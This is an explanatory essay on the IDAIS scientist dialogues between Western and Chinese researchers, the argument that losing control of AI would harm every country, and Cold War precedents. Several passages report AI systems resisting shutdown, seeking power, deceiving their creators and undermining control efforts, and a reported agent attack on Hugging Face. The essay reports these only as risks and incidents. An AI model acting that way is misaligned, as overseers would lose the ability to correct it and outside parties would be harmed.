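# Why Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton support AI safety talks with Chinese scientists

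## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the part the three scientists play

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Western and Chinese scientists discuss catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence and possible rules to address them. At each meeting, a few dozen computer scientists and policy experts spend two to four days together and draft a joint statement, which they sign as individuals. There have been five meetings, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell helped found the series, and Geoffrey Hinton joined later.

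Diplomats call this kind of meeting a Track II dialogue, in which private citizens of rival countries, such as scientists, talk without negotiating for their governments. Official talks are called Track I. Nobody at an IDAIS meeting can commit a state to anything, and a signature there does not bind even the signer's employer. In practice, though, the line between private and official is not always clear. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior executive at a Singapore government agency. They also include people from companies that develop AI, such as Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

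Two dangers recur in the statements. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. A developer can fight misuse by checking who its users are and refusing dangerous requests, but checking users doesn't prevent loss of control.

### Founders, signatories and organisers

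Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting, according to a release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. He also chairs an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and founded CHAI, which helped organise the meeting. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, also a Turing Award winner, is dean of its College of AI, and Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, was the founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research.

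Hinton is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and has won a Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He did not convene the dialogues or sign the Ditchley Park statement, but he signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

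Hinton seems to have attended fewer meetings in person than the organisers' releases suggest. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists him among the "attendees" in Beijing. But Liang and Chen, in *Geoffrey Hinton's first China visit*, date that visit to July 2025, as does the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a group that follows AI safety in China. He was therefore almost certainly not in Beijing in March 2024, though he may have joined by video or only signed the statement. He took part remotely in the Venice meeting, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*. In Shanghai, Hinton and Russell attended in person and Bengio joined remotely, as Gu (2025) reported for a Chinese news site in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)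 says all four conveners attended and signed. It does not mention Hinton, so whether he signed is uncertain.

| Meeting | Bengio | Russell | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Convened, attended, signed | Convened, attended, signed | Did not sign |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Signed; organisers list him as attending | Signed | Signed; almost certainly not there in person |
| Venice, September 2024 | Attended, signed | Attended, signed | Joined remotely, signed |
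| Shanghai, July 2025 | Joined remotely, signed | Attended, signed | Attended, signed |
| London, April 2026 | Attended, signed | Attended, signed | Uncertain |

The scientists lend their names to the meetings, and a small staff organises them. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, ran the first dialogue with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that meeting, and *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* credits them with then founding the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted every dialogue since. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that it had become an independent non-profit with FAR.AI's chief executive on its board. The forum works with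 a local partner for each dialogue, and one partner in Shanghai was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean.

At least part of the money comes from American philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page records two grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures, a foundation that gives on the advice of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists two more grants to the forum, totaling $1,167,513. Those support the forum's AI policy work generally, so it is hard to tell how much reached the dialogues. It is also unclear what the Chinese partners contribute to the meetings they co-host. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs.

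### Ditchley Park, October 2023

According to Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, more than twenty scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe met from 18 to 20 October. Only some of them signed the statement, and the published list has nineteen names. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That timing probably explains why Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly places the dialogue itself at Bletchley Park.

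The signatories warned that users could easily get round developers' safety filters and that AI might soon be capable enough to help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a "serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether." They asked governments to require registration of all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also called for independent audits of the most advanced developers and for leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Governments, in turn, should fund academic and non-profit safety work in at least the same proportion.

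They also wanted red lines, a proposed common rule on things that AI systems should never do or be built to do. Any system that crossed one would be shut down immediately, along with every copy of it. Developers would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would stay within the lines. In the CHAI release, Russell put this more bluntly than the joint text did, saying that developers who cannot show it "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The statement did not list the red lines.

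### Beijing, March 2024

The list came from the second meeting, which the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, hosted on 10 and 11 March. The scientists spent the first day comparing safety research and possible regulation, and ended it with a statement that referred to cooperation during the Cold War. On the second day they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers, who are not neutral, said the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

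The red lines would prohibit AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, or deceive their creators. They would also prohibit systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Self-replication, power-seeking and deception are loss-of-control risks because each would make a system harder to correct or switch off, while weapons and cyberattacks mostly concern misuse.

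The wording is less strict than the word "prohibit" implies. The rule, as quoted by Silicon UK, is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A company could therefore follow the rule and still use AI to build better AI, provided that people approved and took part. The wording doesn't specify how much approval is needed or who must give it.

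### Venice, September 2024

The third meeting dealt mainly with how to tell when a system is getting close to breaking a prohibition, because a list of prohibitions is not much use otherwise. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, lent its Venice building for the meeting. The scientists wrote a draft during the first part and then presented it to policy experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

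Their first proposal was emergency preparedness. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who took part, explained the need to the New York Times by asking, if models began to improve themselves autonomously in six months, "who are you going to call?" The signatories wanted an AI safety authority in each country and an international body to bring these authorities together. Member states would adopt a minimum set of measures, such as model registration, incident reporting and tripwires (conditions agreed in advance that trigger a response). The body might later enforce its standards, for instance by making market access depend on compliance.

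The second was a safety assurance framework, and Gardels reprints it in full. It works in stages:

- Experts set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line.
- A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
- Above them, the developer must submit a safety case: a reasoned argument, of the sort engineers make in other dangerous industries, that the design has a low probability of causing harm.
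- States could require independent experts to approve that case before the developer trains the model further or releases it.
- Monitoring continues after release, with automatic checks that shut the model down if it operates outside the conditions its safety case assumed.

This demand is much stronger than its procedural language suggests. In the same statement, the signatories admitted that researchers had "not yet developed the necessary science" to control very advanced systems. If so, no developer could write an honest, high-confidence safety case for such a system, and a strict regulator would have to stop work on it until that science existed. The signatories did not call for a pause, but their framework could easily lead to one.

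The third proposal was for independent global funds to pay for research on AI safety and on verification, which means ways for one side to check that the other is keeping an agreement without having to trust it. The funds should eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. At Ditchley Park the signatories had instead asked companies to spend a similar share themselves. States would begin verification by checking the test results of developers in their own countries. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' summary, raises the possibility that states could later check each other using audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

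### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. It focused more narrowly on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, and on human control over systems that may become more intelligent than humans. The talks centred on deception. Earlier statements had mostly described loss of control as a future risk, but the 32 signatories now wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts." Concordia AI, whose chief executive was a signatory, saw a heightened sense of urgency in that line and found that much of the rest echoed earlier meetings.

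The signatories repeated familiar requests. They wanted developers of advanced models to give safety assurance by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards. They also wanted countries to agree on global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. They now insisted that the red lines be verifiable, which would be hard for some of the Beijing prohibitions. An inspector can test whether a model is able to copy itself, but it is much less clear what test would show that it seeks power. The signatories also asked for research into systems that are safe by design, with safety built in from the beginning.

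### London, April 2026

The fifth statement is quite different, and almost entirely about misuse. The scientists met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They thought some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged, and they expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

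The signatories proposed more practical remedies than before. On cyberattacks, they asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and to build their own capacity to test advanced models. They wanted models above an agreed level of hacking ability to be tested and, where necessary, delayed, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone." Defenders would get early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. On biology, the signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They also said developers of open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, should look into removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they conceded that this would only delay the danger.

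Loss of control appears only once, in the last paragraph, as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. Misuse also came first at Ditchley Park and makes up part of the Beijing list, but this is the first statement devoted almost entirely to it, and the first in which the signatories confined it to one kind of culprit, non-state actors. A footnote defines these as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. The statement therefore doesn't cover cyberattacks by the American or Chinese government, which probably made it easier for both sides to sign.

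The statement singles out the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate, but its two versions differ slightly on what that involves. In English, the signatories recommend that states "commit to prevention efforts", which each government could do on its own. In the Chinese translation, they recommend that states commit to working together on prevention.

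## The argument that losing control of AI would harm every country

Bengio, Russell and Hinton share one main reason for wanting these talks. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, the country that built it would suffer along with everyone else, so even rivals have an interest in preventing it. Put together, their essays, speeches and interviews give an argument in four steps:

1. Advanced AI might escape human control.
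2. If it did, every country would lose, whichever country had built it.
3. Each country therefore gains when its rival's AI becomes safer.
4. Rivals can therefore share safety methods while they go on competing over everything else.

Bengio's July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* contains the fullest version of this argument. Hinton and Russell have mostly made it in speeches and interviews.

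### From loss of control to a shared interest

Bengio writes that AI might escape control because no developer knows how to make a system at or above human level behave as intended. Such a system might value its own survival, either because somebody gave it that goal or because staying switched on helps it achieve another goal. It would then have a reason to resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

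Hinton said much the same at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the fourth IDAIS meeting ended. He argued that AI agents will want to survive and gain more control, because both help them finish the tasks people set. He doesn't think people could simply switch off a system smarter than themselves, since it would talk its operators out of it. He compared humans in that position to three-year-olds dealing with adults.

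Estimates of the danger vary a lot. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, as Jin and Qian report. Bengio cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave harm on that scale a 5 percent chance, though he admits that such opinions can't settle policy alone. But the argument doesn't need a precise figure. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell argues that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, they should accept at most a one in 100 million chance of extinction. Even if Hinton's estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be thousands of times over that limit.

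The three agree most closely that everyone would lose if AI became uncontrollable. Bengio writes that a rogue superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, "would not respect any border". He argues that it would not then matter which political system anyone preferred, because "We are in the same boat". Hinton had used the same image a year earlier, in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. Russell told Whitworth that countries were recognising that "everyone loses if AI systems become uncontrollable", though he called the United States "to some extent" the odd one out.

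People who want America to race ahead can't easily deny that losing control of AI would endanger America too, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*. The usual case for racing is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. But a system able to defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, if that country lost control. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

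That conclusion seems too quick to me only because, as they acknowledge, they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

A government confident that it can control AI might still prefer to race. But the other two dangers the paper describes, war between great powers and the concentration of power at home, could give it reasons to hold back.

Russell has also made a milder version of the argument that doesn't involve extinction. In January 2025 he told reporters in Hong Kong that if one airline neglects safety and its planes start crashing, the whole industry suffers. Mike Gu reported the remark in *Special attention needed to ensure AI safety, US professor says* (2025), for the state-owned China Daily. This version is easier to believe, but the shared interest is weaker, because an American company might hope to gain customers from a Chinese accident, while nobody could expect to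 profit from a superintelligence that had escaped everyone's control.

Bengio writes that no country would want its rival to make a "globally catastrophic mistake", so the two sides could work together on safety, especially on research that does not also make AI more capable. He adds that countries have the resources to fund both safety and capability research. Russell similarly distinguishes ordinary competition, which he calls healthy, from competition so intense that developers neglect safety.

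### What Hinton thinks countries will and won't share

In his Shanghai speech, Hinton said countries were unlikely to work together on cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons or fake videos that manipulate public opinion, according to RT's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*. RT is Russian state media, but its account fits what Hinton told Yicai. Countries use AI against each other in these areas, so one side's gain is often the other's loss. Hinton expects them to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover because, he told Yicai, their interests on that issue are aligned.

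Hinton proposed a network of institutions to work on training a highly intelligent AI "that doesn't want to get rid of people". Each country would do research on its own systems and share the results. He said a country that found a good method would be "very happy to share it", because it would not want AI to take over anywhere else either. He compared this to Soviet-American cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons.

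Governments had already built something similar. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes an international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, that shares research and ways of testing models. China was not among its first members. By Hinton's reasoning, this is a serious gap, because a safety method does little good if one of the two countries leading AI development never receives it.

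The members of Hinton's network would not have to agree on one approach, and he and Bengio favor different ones. Hinton has suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect people. In *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, Bengio praised the idea but preferred an honest, humble AI that leaves moral choices to humans.

However, the areas Hinton separates overlap. A government that trains AI agents to break into foreign computers is teaching them skills that a runaway system could use to spread. Countries could therefore share everything they knew about making AI benevolent and still raise the risk of losing control through the weapons work that Hinton expects them to keep secret.

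### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that two countries each run an independent 10 percent risk of losing control of their AI, and that a failure in either would destroy both. The chance that both keep control is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, which leaves a 19 percent chance that both are destroyed.

Now suppose the first country gives the second a safety method that halves the second's risk to 5 percent. The chance that both keep control rises to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, and the joint risk falls to 14.5 percent. The first country's own AI is no safer than before, but the country is 4.5 percentage points less likely to be destroyed, even if it receives nothing in return.

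Sharing may also help the rival win the race, since a more reliable AI is usually more useful. If the giver regards domination by its rival as half as bad as extinction, a two-point increase in the risk of domination cancels out a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction. Sharing would then do the giver more harm than good only if it raised the chance of domination by more than 9 points. That is a big change for one safety method to cause, so on these numbers the giver should probably share.

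The result depends heavily on the risk that the giver perceives:

| Risk each country is thought to run | Joint risk before sharing | Joint risk after sharing | Giver's gain | Rise in the chance of domination that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 14.5% | 4.5 points | 9 points |
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.15% | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |

A government that puts the risk at 10 percent would share a method that raised its rival's chance of dominance by two percentage points, but one that puts the risk at 1 percent would refuse. They could disagree even if they agreed on everything else, including how bad extinction would be.

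This result also depends on the two risks being independent. Laboratories in both countries use similar techniques, so their systems might fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, the second country's AI would escape only when the first country's also did. The risk of at least one escape would then be 10 percent both before and after the gift, and the giver would gain nothing. Sharing helps most when the method fixes a fault that the giver has already fixed in its own systems.

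### Whether leaders believe in the risk

Bengio wrote in 2024 that a treaty needs a common interest, and that governments will recognise one only if they understand the risks. He worried that a rival's supremacy would seem a more real threat to them than losing control of AI, because they have centuries of experience with armed conflict and none with runaway AI.

President Donald Trump's remarks in September 2026 largely bear him out. On 13 September Trump said he worried about ceding America's lead to China and that winning would help to address the risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports. Trump sees an American lead as protection, which is almost the reverse of the scientists'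 argument. Bengio wants China's AI to be safer because an accident there would reach America.

He sounded more flexible in November. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, but he rejected any that would put America in "a deep second position" and claimed that China had none, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Russell had already called the belief that China doesn't regulate AI a false narrative, because developers there must submit their systems to government testing. Ten days after the CBS remarks, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He was now willing to discuss risk but had not accepted that people might lose control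 of AI.

It is harder to tell what China's leaders believe. Russell said in Hong Kong that several senior Chinese politicians were aware of the danger to humanity from uncontrolled AI. But when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. Amodei had also argued for keeping advanced chips from China, so the ministry may have objected to that more than to the safety warning. A country that is behind in AI development also has reasons to favour limits on the country ahead, whether or not it fears extinction.

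Events in 2026 made loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in one of a series of hacks by AI agents. The attack was far less serious than the catastrophe Bengio describes, but it showed that agents could harm people outside the company that built them. Amodei cited it as a reason to slow down. Trump made his "hoax" remark two months after the attack. In 2025 an unnamed head of an AI company had told Russell that governments would not regulate effectively without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and so far the American response fits that prediction.

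### Bengio's extension of the argument to misuse

In 2026 Bengio began to press a version of the argument that requires leaders to believe much less, based on what criminals, terrorists and other third parties could do with AI. He was responding to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company declined to release publicly in April. Bengio told Bloomberg in June that Mythos had shown AI could "be weaponized". He called this a global security problem, because someone in one country could use AI developed in another to attack a third.

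Each government is therefore exposed to the other's models. Bengio said China had even more reason to talk than the United States because the leading models were American. He expected Chinese models to match their hacking abilities within six to twelve months. In a passage reproduced in *Yoshua Bengio on international cooperation*, he proposed that the two governments agree that companies should evaluate the most pressing dangers, cyberattacks now and biological weapons later, and not deploy AI in forms that allowed such uses.

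Bengio's proposal, like the London statement he signed in April, mainly concerns attackers whom neither state controls. It doesn't conflict with Hinton's view that countries won't cooperate on cyberattacks, because Hinton was talking about states attacking each other.

The argument doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction, as American policy shows. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of official talks to Mythos. Trump had called an AI takeover a hoax, but a week later the two governments agreed to keep talking and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and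 Kok, 2026).

But the losses from misuse are less evenly shared. A runaway superintelligence would threaten everyone, while a criminal group can choose its victims, and a government may not be very concerned if those victims are all in a rival country. The precautions wouldn't burden both countries equally either. Almost all of China's models are open source, so anyone can download and alter them. Keeping them from third parties would mean giving up much of China's strategy for spreading its technology. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure to do so as an attempt to hold back its industry.

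An agreement on misuse would also leave out much of what the scientists want, because two governments could keep their models away from terrorists and still race to build systems that neither could control. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with cyberattacks, weapons and dangerous malfunctions, but they suggest that officials could also exchange methods for making models do what users intend and for keeping them inside secure environments. Those methods would also help against loss of control, even if the officials never discussed extinction.

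## The Cold War precedent and the Pugwash conferences

The scientists' main evidence that rivals can act on a shared interest comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons and still agreed on some limits. In the Beijing statement, as quoted by Silicon UK, all three scientists and their fellow signatories recalled that "international scientific and governmental co-ordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

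It is undisputed that governments coordinated during the Cold War, but harder to show that scientists had much to do with it. The argument that they did usually rests on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met from 1957 to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, explicitly presents IDAIS as a successor to Pugwash. He is not a neutral observer, because the Berggruen Institute publishes Noema and hosted the Venice meeting.

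### From the manifesto to the Nobel Prize

In July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (not Stuart Russell) published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The two men asked scientists from East and West to meet "as human beings, members of the species Man" and propose ways to reduce the nuclear danger. Two years later 22 scientists, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China, met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. After 1960 China sent no scientists to the Pugwash conferences until the 1980s, so none were taking part when it tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964.

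Gardels credits the conferences with influencing five agreements: the Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993). In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project and helped found the conferences. The Nobel committee honoured their "efforts", a safer claim than saying the conferences caused the treaties.

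### How much Pugwash contributed to the treaties

A meeting of scientists can produce a treaty only if the scientists agree on technical facts and take them to their leaders, and the leaders then do something they would not have done anyway. Pugwash achieved much of this on the test ban. The American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, because the Soviets did not want many foreign inspectors in their country. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, scientists from both countries jointly suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

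Kennedy's government wanted more inspections, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the part of the problem the scientists had worked on. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public fear of radioactive fallout probably did more to produce the treaty than the scientists' work did.

There is better evidence that Pugwash influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. From 1964, Western scientists argued at Pugwash that missile defences were dangerous because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Soviet leaders resisted this argument, and Premier Alexei Kosygin was still defending such systems when he met President Johnson in 1967. In 1972, his government signed the treaty, which strictly limited them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that Soviet scientists who had accepted the Western argument helped to change their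 leaders' minds. But missile defence was also expensive, and Soviet leaders wanted to stop an American system, so it is hard to say how much the scientists influenced the decision.

The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose its delegates with the Communist Party's approval, and they rarely criticised their government in front of foreigners. This made them less independent but also more useful, because they had access to people in power. Evangelista finds that few people outside the leadership could influence policy in such a centralised state, but that those who did reach a leader could have a large effect.

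### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, one of the treaties on Gardels's list, failed badly. It prohibits countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business while its scientists turned diseases such as anthrax and plague into weapons.

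The leaders listened to scientists in this case too. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged the Kremlin to use new genetic engineering methods to develop weapons. Advice from eminent scientists can make a government more dangerous as well as less.

Friendly contact with foreign colleagues did not expose the Soviet biological weapons programme either. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons and taken part in Pugwash, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found the official story plausible. He later led the research that disproved it, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Western governments had meanwhile learned the scale of the effort from a defector,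 and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

A government has less reason to cheat on an agreement about loss of control, since cheating would endanger the government itself. But Soviet leaders accepted the risk of a weapons accident at home because they thought they could manage the weapons and gain from having them. A government equally confident about its AI might accept the risk too.

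### Hinton's exchange with Richard Dearlove

Hinton draws on the Cold War more cautiously than Gardels does. On 24 July 2025, during the fourth IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, the podcast One Decision released *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), his conversation with Richard Dearlove, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6. Hinton made the same case for joint research on benevolent AI as in his Shanghai speech two days later, and compared such research to the way the Soviet Union and America had worked together to prevent a nuclear war.

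Dearlove compared this to the strategic arms limitation talks and suggested that Hinton's argument led to a global disarmament treaty. "I don't think we can do that," Hinton replied. He said nobody will stop developing AI because it is mostly very good, with uses in healthcare, education and industry, whereas nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up. He added that AI development is also much harder to monitor. A country would need access to all its rivals' servers to see what they were building, and they would refuse because an inspector could then "see everything".

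Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, which weakens the argument that AI is too useful to restrict by treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries run nuclear power stations while inspectors check that they are not diverting material to bombs. A treaty on AI could similarly restrict a few dangerous kinds of system and leave the rest alone.

Monitoring is the bigger obstacle. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the two sides in the Cold War developed ways to check missiles, including satellite observation, on-site inspection and exchanges of data. Satellites that can count missile silos can't show what a company is training inside a data centre.

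Hinton's position is in some tension with the Shanghai statement's call for verifiable red lines, which he signed that same week. He can hold both views if checking for a few prohibited behaviours requires much less access than monitoring everything a rival develops. Bengio has proposed ways of doing such checks, but Hinton's narrower parallel doesn't depend on them, because two countries can share research on benevolent AI, or warn each other of an accident, without allowing access to their servers.

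### How freely the Chinese participants can speak

Soviet delegates would have recognised the constraints on Chinese experts today. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, and that some repeat messages they may not believe. But they have considerable freedom to speak on questions the leadership has not settled. The essay also rejects the suspicion that Chinese talk of AI safety is a show for foreigners, because much of it is in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and is not promoted abroad.

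At home, Yao has spoken bluntly about the dangers of AI, in terms a government press office would be unlikely to use. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

Contradicting national policy would be a harder test. Fu Ying, the former diplomat, publicly disagreed with Bengio in 2025 about open-source models. Bengio warns that openly releasing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe, while Fu argued that openness makes problems easier to find. But she was defending an approach that much of China's AI industry depends on, so the episode doesn't show whether she could argue the opposite.

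The two countries' experts may also agree less than the atmosphere at IDAIS suggests. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there about safety and red lines, Silicon UK reports. But in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in other Track II talks describes Americans who worry mainly about catastrophic risks and loss of control, and Chinese policymakers and industry figures who are more concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. IDAIS probably reaches agreement partly because it invites people who already share fears about AI. That makes a joint statement easier to write, but it leaves the signatories with more people to persuade at home.

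### Their influence in China

Several of the Chinese participants are well placed to do that persuading. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar, advises China's cabinet and has signed IDAIS statements. In February 2025 he, Yao and Fu helped set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together universities and state-backed research centres and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, America and other countries.

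Some of the association's language seems to have come from the dialogues. In Venice, in September 2024, the signatories had asked for more scientific consensus "on risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. Five months later, in a document shared at its launch, the association asked for both in nearly the same words. This is good evidence that ideas from IDAIS reached a body with government support. In the Chinese version, however, the association asks only for early warnings about dangerous systems and doesn't mention thresholds. Singer and colleagues noticed a similar difference in the association's name, which puts safety before development in English but reverses the order in Chinese.

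The association has little power. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff or budget, and no sign that it tested models as the British institute does. They suspect that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. China has since built a bigger platform of its own. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that 29 countries signed an agreement with China in July 2026 to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

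China's leaders have nevertheless begun to talk more like the scientists. The official summary of a Politburo study session in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. In November 2026, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). An advisory committee that Xue chaired had used almost the same phrase in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. If scientists gave Xi this idea, they may well have done so through Chinese institutions, without help from the dialogues.

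### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, seven months after the Ditchley Park meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander say that a different series of Track II talks, which the Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua research centre have run since 2019, helped lay the groundwork. They don't explain what those talks contributed. Fu leads the Tsinghua centre, so the two series share at least one influential participant.

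The Geneva talks went badly, at least from the American side. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their industry. Some Americans complained afterwards that China had sent mostly diplomats and policy generalists, who did not seriously discuss the risks of advanced AI. Technical agreement among scientists does little good if the officials who meet are not equipped to use it.

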